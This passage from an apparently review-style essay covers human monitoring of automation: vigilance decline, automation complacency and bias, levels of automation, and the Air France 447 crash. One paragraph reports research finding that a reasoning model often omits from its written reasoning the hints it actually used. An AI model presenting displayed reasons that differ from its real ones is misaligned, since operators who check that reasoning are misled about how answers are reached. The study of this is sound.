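Donald Broadbent argued in 1961 that a stricter criterion explained the decline, and his experiments with Margaret Gregory supported him. In 1963 Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell too. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) follows this disagreement through six decades, and researchers still haven't settled it.

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, at least one about every 2.5 seconds, and the watcher has to compare each with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments testing this, some people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of otherwise identical tones, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Others listened to bursts of noise for one that contained a tone, which didn't require remembering a standard. The sounds came either 15 or 30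 times a minute. Everyone's criterion became stricter, but sensitivity fell only for people who were listening for the louder tone at the faster rate.

The clock test seems to meet both of Parasuraman's conditions, since the pointer jumps every second and the watcher has to remember how long a normal jump is. But when Jane Mackworth compared it with a version in which the pointer moved smoothly and occasionally paused, sensitivity fell only in the smooth version. The two conditions make a loss of sensitivity more likely but don't guarantee it.

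In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 conditions tested, including many outside Parasuraman's category. The average effect size was fairly large, at 0.71. David Thomson and colleagues later replied that much of the apparent loss could be an artefact of having too few false alarms to measure.

For example, suppose a watcher makes no false alarms in 200 ordinary events, either early or late in the watch. The formula for *d′* doesn't work with a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers often substitute half an event, or 0.25%. If hits then fall from 85% to 70%, *d′* appears to drop from 3.8 to 3.3. The watcher may simply have become more reluctant to respond, but false alarms were already at zero and couldn't fall to show it.

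Thomson's group tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For some participants, they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the targets with only the lures.

Other researchers dispute this argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far as a claim about every kind of watch. A newer method plots detection against signal strength, which also lets researchers estimate lapses, when the watcher isn't attending at all. The first study to use it found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). A loss of sensitivity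 is therefore the least certain part of the decrement, though it remains plausible for fast tasks that rely on memory.

### Why watchers get worse

Signal detection theory describes the decline but doesn't explain it. The explanation matters to control room designers because two of the main candidates call for opposite remedies. If watching wears people out, designers should make the job easier, but if it bores them, designers should give them more to do.

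Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard, stressful work that drains a limited supply of mental resources. Performance does fall faster on more demanding tasks, and faster still after loss of sleep. People also rate watching as hard work, often harder than mental arithmetic. In one experiment described in the National Academies Press chapter, three hours of watching for brighter lights raised people's stress hormones, as did a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. In another, reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes.

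Mackworth's telephone call is hard for this theory to explain, because a request to try harder shouldn't restore a depleted resource. A defender can say that the subject still had some of the resource left and had stopped using it, but then the decline depends at least partly on how much the subject chooses to use. Researchers also seldom say what the resource physically is. One proposal is glycogen, a store of sugar in the brain, although Hemmerich and colleagues say this idea needs much more testing.

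The second view is that the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders. People report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on. In some experiments, people did better with a second task than with an easy watch alone, and more varied tasks have also helped.

Keeping watchers busy is not enough to stop their attention from declining. In 1956 Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews gave subjects a second key to press for every ordinary jump of the pointer, so they responded every second, but their performance still declined. Robert Wilkinson added a buzzer every four seconds to a test in which people watched for a flash of light, and the decline became steeper. These results suggest that making operators click "confirm" at intervals may not keep them alert.

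A third group of theories explains the decline as a sensible shift of effort. As time passes without a signal, the watcher weighs the benefit of paying attention against other uses of the mind, perhaps unconsciously. This fits the effect of the telephone call and the finding that rewards briefly improve performance. An analysis of 30 published studies supports the related idea that people expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate.

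Broadbent had already noticed a problem with explanations based on expectation. Radar observers and factory inspectors knew from long experience how rare their signals were, but they still got worse during each watch. The radar observers also had about as strong an incentive to pay attention as anyone could have. If people weigh the costs unconsciously, the theory can still be consistent with both facts, but it becomes harder to test.

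One recent study found a marked decline when mental load was low or high, but none when it was moderate. That would reconcile the first two theories, but other experiments haven't always reproduced the result. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will account for the decline, because each is partly true and several processes probably operate at once. That seems right, but it means a designer can't tell in advance whether a job needs more activity or less.

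### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started looking. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening luggage.

| Pictures containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

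The targets were no harder to see in the last condition. But when very few pictures contain a target, people learn to say "nothing there" quickly and often stop looking before they reach it.

This effect differs from tiredness because it depends on how often targets appear, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching. A break can restore someone who has watched for an hour, but weapons in luggage will be just as rare afterward. The two effects can occur together. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and varied the share of rows containing an oversized disk from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common and, separately, tended to fall with time on the task.

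According to signal detection theory, some of the low-prevalence effect is a sensible response to rare signals. In the clock test, one jump in 150 is a signal. A watcher with a sensitivity of 3.1 would make the fewest mistakes, counting misses and false reports equally, by setting the criterion so high that they missed just over half the signals. An employer who judges screeners by overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare targets.

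### How large is the decline in real jobs?

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argues that experimenters largely create the decrement by making people watch something they have no reason to care about. Missing a signal in the laboratory has almost no consequences for the subject, and the smooth curves of declining performance are group averages that many individuals don't follow.

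Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. In a two-hour simulation for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watching an air traffic display with 16 aircraft took longer to notice changes as time went on. Soldiers also became slower to spot targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and the researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour. However, one study of people reading mammograms found no loss of sensitivity over time.

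Most of this evidence comes from simulations, which need far more signals than real jobs provide. The FAA's test had ten every half-hour, whereas real sentries, as See points out, may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. One signal a month is too few to measure a decline from one half-hour to the next, so the size of the decrement in such jobs is largely unknown. The rarity of signals may well cause people to miss more of them than time on watch does. People who monitor reliable automation may face the same problem because its failures are rare, apart from any complacency it encourages.

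### What helps

Changing the signal often works better than urging people to pay attention. Teichner (1972) found in 37 studies that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal to begin with. In an experiment by D. C. Fraser, people watched a series of circles for an oversized one. They got worse over time when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that remained until they responded, and they were as quick at the end as at the start. If a machine can detect its own fault, a warning that stays on until somebody deals with it avoids much of the problem, but supervisors are still needed for the faults the machine can't detect.

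Rest is the best-supported remedy for declining attention, and Mackworth's pattern of alternating half-hours of watch and rest remains reasonable where staffing allows. Sleep matters at least as much. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Training can also help. In a 1981 experiment, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they recognised the targets automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Such training is harder to arrange for operators whose next emergency may be unlike anything they have practised.

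Two watchers who each miss 30% of signals independently should together miss only 9%. Several experiments found that teams detected more signals than one person, but others found no benefit, and in at least one the team did worse than a person working alone. One possible reason teams don't always help is that each watcher relies on the other. A 1969 study found that company improved a watcher's performance only when the other person could see how well the watcher was doing.

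Feedback kept Mackworth's subjects at full efficiency for two hours, but it requires someone who already knows which events are signals. One solution is to plant artificial signals and tell the watcher afterwards whether they caught them. This also makes signals more common, and people who practise with frequent signals continue to detect more when signals become rarer. However, watchers will probably raise more false alarms, and they spend some of their time on artificial signals.

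## Laboratory tests of people who monitor automation

Mackworth's subjects only had to watch for signals and press a key in response. Operators of automated systems usually have other work as well, and when the machine fails they may have to do its job. Psychologists have studied this by having a person work with an automated aid for a while and then making the aid fail. These experiments provide most of the evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem.

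### Endsley and Kiris: facts without understanding

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people navigation problems about car journeys. Each problem described the circumstances of a trip and several ways of making it, and the participant or the computer had to choose one. Four of the five groups had help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The groups differed in how much control they kept, and the conditions correspond roughly to steps on Sheridan's ten-level scale.

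| Condition | Who chose the route | Sheridan's level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant, without help | 1 |
| Decision support | The participant, after seeing the system's advice | 4 |
| Consensual | The system, if the participant agreed | 5 |
| Monitored | The system, unless the participant vetoed it | 6 |
| Full automation | The system, while the participant watched | 10 |

Then the expert system broke down, and everyone had to choose unaided. People who had watched full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand all along. The three intermediate groups' decision times fell in between and did not differ reliably from one another.

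Endsley and Kiris also asked participants about the facts of the scenario (perception) and what those facts meant for the trip. The fully automated group knew the facts about as well as the manual group but understood them less well.

This difference helps to identify the cause. Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations: inattention and complacency, poorer feedback from the system, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. If people had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts too. Their workload ratings also did not differ between conditions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was most likely. A driver choosing between the motorway and a back road has to work out whether the reported traffic will make them late, while a driver watching a program choose can read the same report without working that out. Similarly, in memory experiments,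 people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

The delay was in making decisions about a simple problem, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a pilot or plant operator would cope. It also didn't test whether people notice that automation has failed, which is half of the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants didn't have to notice the expert system's failure, because the next problem arrived without an answer.

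### Engine gauges and complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether people notice automation failures in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants did three tasks at once on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, balanced the fuel in several tanks, and oversaw automation that monitored engine gauges and corrected most abnormal readings. They were supposed to step in when the automation missed one.

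The gauges went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 of those 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute period for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant-reliability groups did similarly badly whether the automation was fairly good or missed nearly half the faults. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught almost all of the automation's failures, whether its reliability was constant or varied. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people missed many failures only when other work competed for their attention.

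These figures imply that a person and the varying machine together catch more faults than a person and the constant machine, even though the varying machine catches fewer by itself and the person has to work harder. The constant machine catches 87.5% of faults, and a person who catches a third of the rest brings the total to about 92%. The varying machine catches only 72% on average, but a person who catches 82% of the rest brings the total to 95%.

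Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to calling this complacency. Someone with three jobs cannot look at the gauges all the time, so even an ideal monitor would miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should look and show that they look less often. This is a fair criticism of counting misses alone, but it is hard to believe that 33% was the best participants could do, since others with the same three jobs managed 82%.

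Failures were also far more frequent in the experiment than they are in real automation. People often miss the first failure and then catch more of the later ones, because they have learned that failures happen. Experiments with a failure every few minutes may therefore underestimate how many people would miss one that comes after months without any.

### Automation bias

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) distinguished automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency is a monitoring problem in which a person with several tasks checks a usually reliable machine less than its failures warrant. Automation bias is a decision problem in which a person follows the machine's advice, or assumes that nothing is wrong because the machine gave no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary.

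Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the bias in 1999, using another simulated flight task. Some participants had an aid that alerted them to events, and others had only the instruments. Everyone knew that the instruments were always right, and those with the aid knew that it might not be. When the aid failed to signal an event, its users made omission errors, missing the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, its users made commission errors, following the recommendation 65% of the time.

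Omission errors can be fatal, as in a 1987 crash at Detroit. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off without setting the flaps. The aircraft's alarm for this mistake did not work, and the crew had not checked the setting themselves. Only one person on board survived.

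Either complacency or automation bias can lead to an omission error, because a person who hears no alarm and doesn't look at the instruments is both failing to check and relying on the alarm's silence. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat the two problems as overlapping and trace both to attention. Commission errors are easier to separate from complacency because some people follow wrong advice even after looking at the readings that contradict it. Getting them to look more often would not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

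### The lumberjack effect

If automation makes people worse at handling its failures, more automation might make them even worse. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey tested this in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that tall trees fall harder.

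Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. It compares every pair of conditions in an experiment and subtracts the pairs in which more automation did worse from those in which it did better, then adjusts for ties. They treated a pair as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. Endsley and Kiris's five conditions, for example, make ten pairs. After the breakdown, the more automated condition was worse in seven of them, and the three pairs of intermediate conditions were tied, so

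τ = −7 / √(10 × 7) ≈ −0.84.

A value of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 means that every increase lowered it. The table gives the averages.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
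| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the result for workload is borderline. The individual experiments are less consistent. Of the eleven that measured awareness, four found no effect of automation and two found an improvement.

The decline after failures seemed steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In air traffic control, that is roughly the difference between a program that highlights two aircraft on converging courses and one that recommends turning the left-hand aircraft. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever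 they may have to take over.

That advice fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still chooses the action has to think about what the information means. But the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1. τ also measures how consistently automation made a difference, not how large it was. An experiment in which full automation delayed people by two seconds could have the same τ as one in which it doubled their errors.

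The meta-analysis compares degrees of automation, and the engine-gauge experiment varied reliability. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley combines the two in what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. If this is right, engineers cannot solve the problem by making automation fail less often, although the benefit of fewer failures may still outweigh the overseers' reduced awareness and ability to take over.

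### Professional operators in nuclear simulators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argue that the results may hold only for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. They looked separately at the other four experiments and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. In one of the four, military personnel did tasks outside their own specialty. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. The four experiments include too few relevant measurements to show that professionals are immune, but they don't support applying the student results to professionals either.

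In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four older studies from nuclear control-room simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts searched the records for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these cases and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

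In a 1998 study, experts sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. A real plant has many controllers, safety interlocks and automatic sequences running at once, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one level. Even if the lumberjack effect is real, a designer can't use it to choose between two control rooms without knowing which is more automated.

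The other two studies tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a long series of checks and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or how participants handled failures. The participants worked alone, and most may have been engineers rather than licensed operators. The second study used licensed crews and compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

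### The reply from Wickens and Onnasch

In 2020 some of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They point out that the failure in the second experiment was a plant valve that would not close, and that the procedure system never failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. A working aid could easily help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more.

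They also dispute the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which readings had been important in the scenario, but an experienced operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley's method is to stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators about the current state of the system, which is closer to what an operator needs to know in an emergency.

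Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between normal and abnormal conditions. It also had only eight crews in each condition. A comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. In their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

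In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still saw no reason to dismiss results that show no effect, and they suspected that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. In 2024 they argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In several aviation accidents, the automation worked as its designers intended but acted on false sensor readings.

The objection about the valve seems to show that the experiment is not a refutation. The experiment is still useful evidence about a different and common situation, in which the plant fails but the automation keeps working. Licensed crews in that situation did no worse with more automation. The student experiments are better evidence that automation causes the decline when it fails, because the experimenter changes only the automation and then takes it away. They are much weaker evidence of how large the decline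 would be in a crew with years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult.

Nuclear studies have also had mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered awareness, much as Onnasch and colleagues would predict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to narrow the gap between novices and professionals by running three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. An experiment would settle more of the dispute if it put licensed crews in a realistic simulator and had the procedure system itself skip a step.

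### Intermediate levels of automation

Endsley and Kiris's results suggested that automating only part of the work would leave operators enough to do to stay involved. Kaber and Endsley tested this with a game-like task in which 30 students had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were always too many boxes, so students had to decide which to go for.

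Kaber and Endsley divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and tested ten ways of sharing these tasks between a person and a computer. In some trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. In others, they paused the simulation three times while students answered questions about it.

The best combination depended on what Kaber and Endsley measured. Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and the computer only helped carry out the plan. They missed the fewest when the computer helped generate options or generated them alone. They recovered best from a failure if they had been selecting boxes one at a time. They recovered worse if they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process later, probably because they were thinking about future boxes when the failure came.

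As in Endsley and Kiris's study, understanding was the only part of awareness that differed between conditions, but this time it was better when the computer shared or took over the selection, even under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students being too busy to take in the situation when they had to select as well as plan. Awareness also tended to rise with automation in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a similar task and the same ten combinations.

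Making choices probably helps people understand a situation only if they have time to think. "Intermediate" automation is therefore too vague to be a design rule, because it covers both a system that leaves someone choosing among actions at a manageable pace and one that leaves them a few leftover tasks at a frantic pace. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm the performance of the whole system if it makes the operator's workload more diffuse without reducing it.

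### Automation that varies with workload

Adaptive automation takes over more work when the operator is struggling and gives work back when things are quiet, which should limit overload and keep the operator in practice. The Apache helicopter's software was an early example. In a review of the idea for nuclear plants, the NRC gives high workload and poor performance as typical triggers for changing the division of work.

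The best evidence for giving work back to people comes from the engine-gauge task. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy switched the automation off for ten minutes in the middle of a session, so that participants had to watch the gauges themselves. When it came back on, they caught more of its failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout. The benefit was similar whether the switch came at a fixed time or only after a participant had been doing badly.

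*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports an experiment in which thirty people did a control task while also monitoring a gauge. Automation ran for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time under automation strongly affected workload and performance on the gauge, but had little effect on awareness or performance on the control task. The shares were set in advance, so the experiment did not test automation that responds to the operator's needs.

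Such a machine takes over when the operator is busiest, but people missed the automation's failures in 1993 because they were busy with other tasks. Designers may get more benefit from handing work back during quiet periods than from taking it away during busy ones. Handing it back without warning is risky, though, because an operator who has been out of the control loop needs time to catch up.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

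Another remedy is transparency, which means showing the operator what the machine is doing and why. Slides published by NASA present it as a way to reduce the larger problems that come with more automation. A common scheme, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, divides this information into three levels modelled on Endsley's account of situation awareness: the machine's current goal and actions, its reasons, and what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

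In a typical experiment, a program recommends which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and is sometimes wrong because it omits a factor such as fog or a blocked road. If the display gives the reasons for a recommendation, the operator can see that fog is not among them. In 2024, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on transparency and found generally promising effects on awareness and performance, without a consistent increase in workload.

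Transparency works well here because the operator knows something the machine doesn't. It should help less when the machine has a false sensor reading and the operator has no other source of information, because the display will then give a coherent reason for doing the wrong thing. More explanation can also be worse. In experiments, people behaved less complacently when a program gave some reasons than when it gave none, but complacency increased again when the program gave so much detail that the meaning became ambiguous.

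A further problem with AI models is that the reasons they display may not be the real ones. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An operator who checked that reasoning carefully could become more confident in the answer while misunderstanding how the model reached it.

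Researchers have rarely tested how people supervise AI agents of this kind. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the assumptions behind them hold less well for agents, including the assumption that someone can supervise the system. An agent may be opaque, change as it accumulates memory, and delegate work to other agents. This makes it harder for an operator to predict what the agent will do, and leaves less time to intervene. Richard and colleagues argue that an operator's presence alone is not evidence of oversight. They do not assess whether people can supervise such agents, partly because that would require experiments with human subjects. It would also require an agent whose behaviour is stable enough to measure, since an operator can't learn how far to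 rely on a system that keeps changing.

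## Air France 447: a crew takes over after the autopilot disconnects

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, published ten years before the engine-gauge experiment, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. She used "irony" to mean a result opposite to the one people expected. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

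Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because people are poor at watching for rare events, designers add alarms, and then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. An operator who checks the machine's decisions has no sound basis for overruling them if the company installed the machine because it decides better than the operator does.

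Taking over is harder still. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct, and someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing as well, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A sudden failure leaves no time for this and often calls for unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have probably declined needs more skill than normal.

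Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was out of the question. However, a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down, but nobody can shut down an aircraft in the air. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

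The argument draws on what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention. It gives good reasons to expect bad takeovers but no estimate of how often they happen. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a useful comparison because the flight recorders preserved the pilots' words and control movements.

### The aircraft and its crew

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed two years after the crash. Times are in UTC.

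The Airbus A330 had three pilots so that each could rest. Shortly after 2:00, as the aircraft was entering a belt of tropical storms, the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, went to lie down and left two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The other copilot, who was 37 and had 6,547 hours, was responsible for monitoring. In practice both were supervising, because the autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

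An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. If ice crystals block one, the pressure inside drops and the displayed speed drops with it. In an example BEA worked out for an A330 in cruise, the displayed speed falls from 272 knots to 97 while the real speed stays the same, and the displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet.

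The flight controls also use airspeed readings. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, lift collapses and the aircraft stalls. Under "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. If the computers reject the airspeed readings, they switch to "alternate law", which removes this protection and relies on a stall warning instead.

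### From 2:10:05 to 2:14:28

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The control law changed, and the automatic thrust disconnected a few seconds later. The pilots heard the disconnection alarm, felt the aircraft roll to the right and soon saw the displayed speeds drop sharply. They received no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. They needed to infer that the aircraft was still flying at about its earlier speed and that they should keep its pitch and thrust roughly unchanged. BEA's simulation indicates that without pilot input the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its altitude would have changed little.

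The flying pilot said "I have the controls", countered the roll with large movements of the stick and also pulled the nose up. The nose rose from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft began climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then read out that the control law had changed. The crew had found the central symptom within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. They still had to connect it with Air France's procedure for doubtful airspeed, which would have given them a safe nose angle and thrust setting, but neither pilot mentioned the procedure.

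The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand display began showing the correct speed again, 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. Anyone looking at it had to work out that the reading was now correct and that the aircraft was becoming too slow. The right-hand display was about to recover too, but the monitoring pilot, trying to help, switched it to a probe that was still blocked.

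At 2:10:51 the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket-like noise, started again, and this time it continued for 54 seconds. The aircraft probably began to shake a few seconds later. An A330 pilot has no display of the angle of attack, so the crew had to recognise the stall from the warning, the shaking and the loss of speed. Recovery required pushing the nose down, but the flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed readings agreed at 185 knots, so the original sensor failure was over. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

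The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was again close to 35,000 feet, its altitude when he left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The angle of attack, at which air meets the wings, was more than 40 degrees. Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall had worsened. The designers had programmed the computers to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and might otherwise cause false alarms. The captain had to infer a stall from the rapid descent and raised nose, while his two colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything.

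About 35 seconds after the captain returned, the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The measured speeds rose enough to become valid, which set off the stall warning again. But the warning did not always follow a correct action. It returned ten times in the last three minutes, twice after a nose-up movement.

BEA thought that by then only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees up at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody in the cockpit had correctly identified the stall aloud.

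### How well the ironies fit

The handover closely matches what Bainbridge described. The pilots had to take over because the autopilot could not fly without reliable airspeed, and they faced the same problem with controls that now left less room for error. The flying pilot took about 40 seconds to stop the aircraft rocking from side to side, much like an out-of-practice operator who keeps overshooting. BEA attributes the rocking to surprise and to the unfamiliar response of the controls in alternate law.

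Lack of practice is a plausible cause too. In the previous six months the flying pilot had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot does most of the flying between takeoff and landing. But much of the skill he lacked had never been taught to him, rather than fading from disuse. Airlines gave their crews little or no practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the air is thin and small movements of the stick have large effects. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season, but at low altitude and without the many failure messages that appeared over the Atlantic.

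The captain is the clearest example of someone who takes over without knowing the current situation. He returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, having missed the climb and most of the warnings. To diagnose the stall, he would have had to ask the copilots what had happened, and there was no time.

The claim about monitoring fits much less well. The copilots had been discussing the weather and adjusting the route, BEA heard no sign of drowsiness on the recording, and the copilots responded to the disconnection at once, so the vigilance decrement explains little of this accident. They did not understand what the symptoms meant, which is closer to Endsley and Kiris's finding that people can know the facts of a situation without understanding it. Bainbridge's question about who notices a faulty alarm does apply, because the stall warning went silent during a stall even though it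 worked as its designers intended.

Other causes have little to do with a supervisor's loss of skill. The probes could not work properly in so many ice crystals. The flight director, a pair of steering guidance bars on the pilot's display, disappeared and came back several times, and from 2:10:47 it showed a command to climb. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed it. He may also have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said he had the impression of speed, and pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed. Both explanations of his actions are informed guesses, because he never said what he was trying to do.

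The crew also coordinated badly. Before leaving the cockpit, the captain had in effect put the less experienced copilot in charge, but he had not said so in front of both copilots. After the disconnection, the other copilot gradually took the lead. Pilots of an A330 cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick, and the monitoring pilot told his colleague to descend without giving a target nose angle. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without announcing it. Better manual skills would have helped, as would clearer communication between the two pilots.

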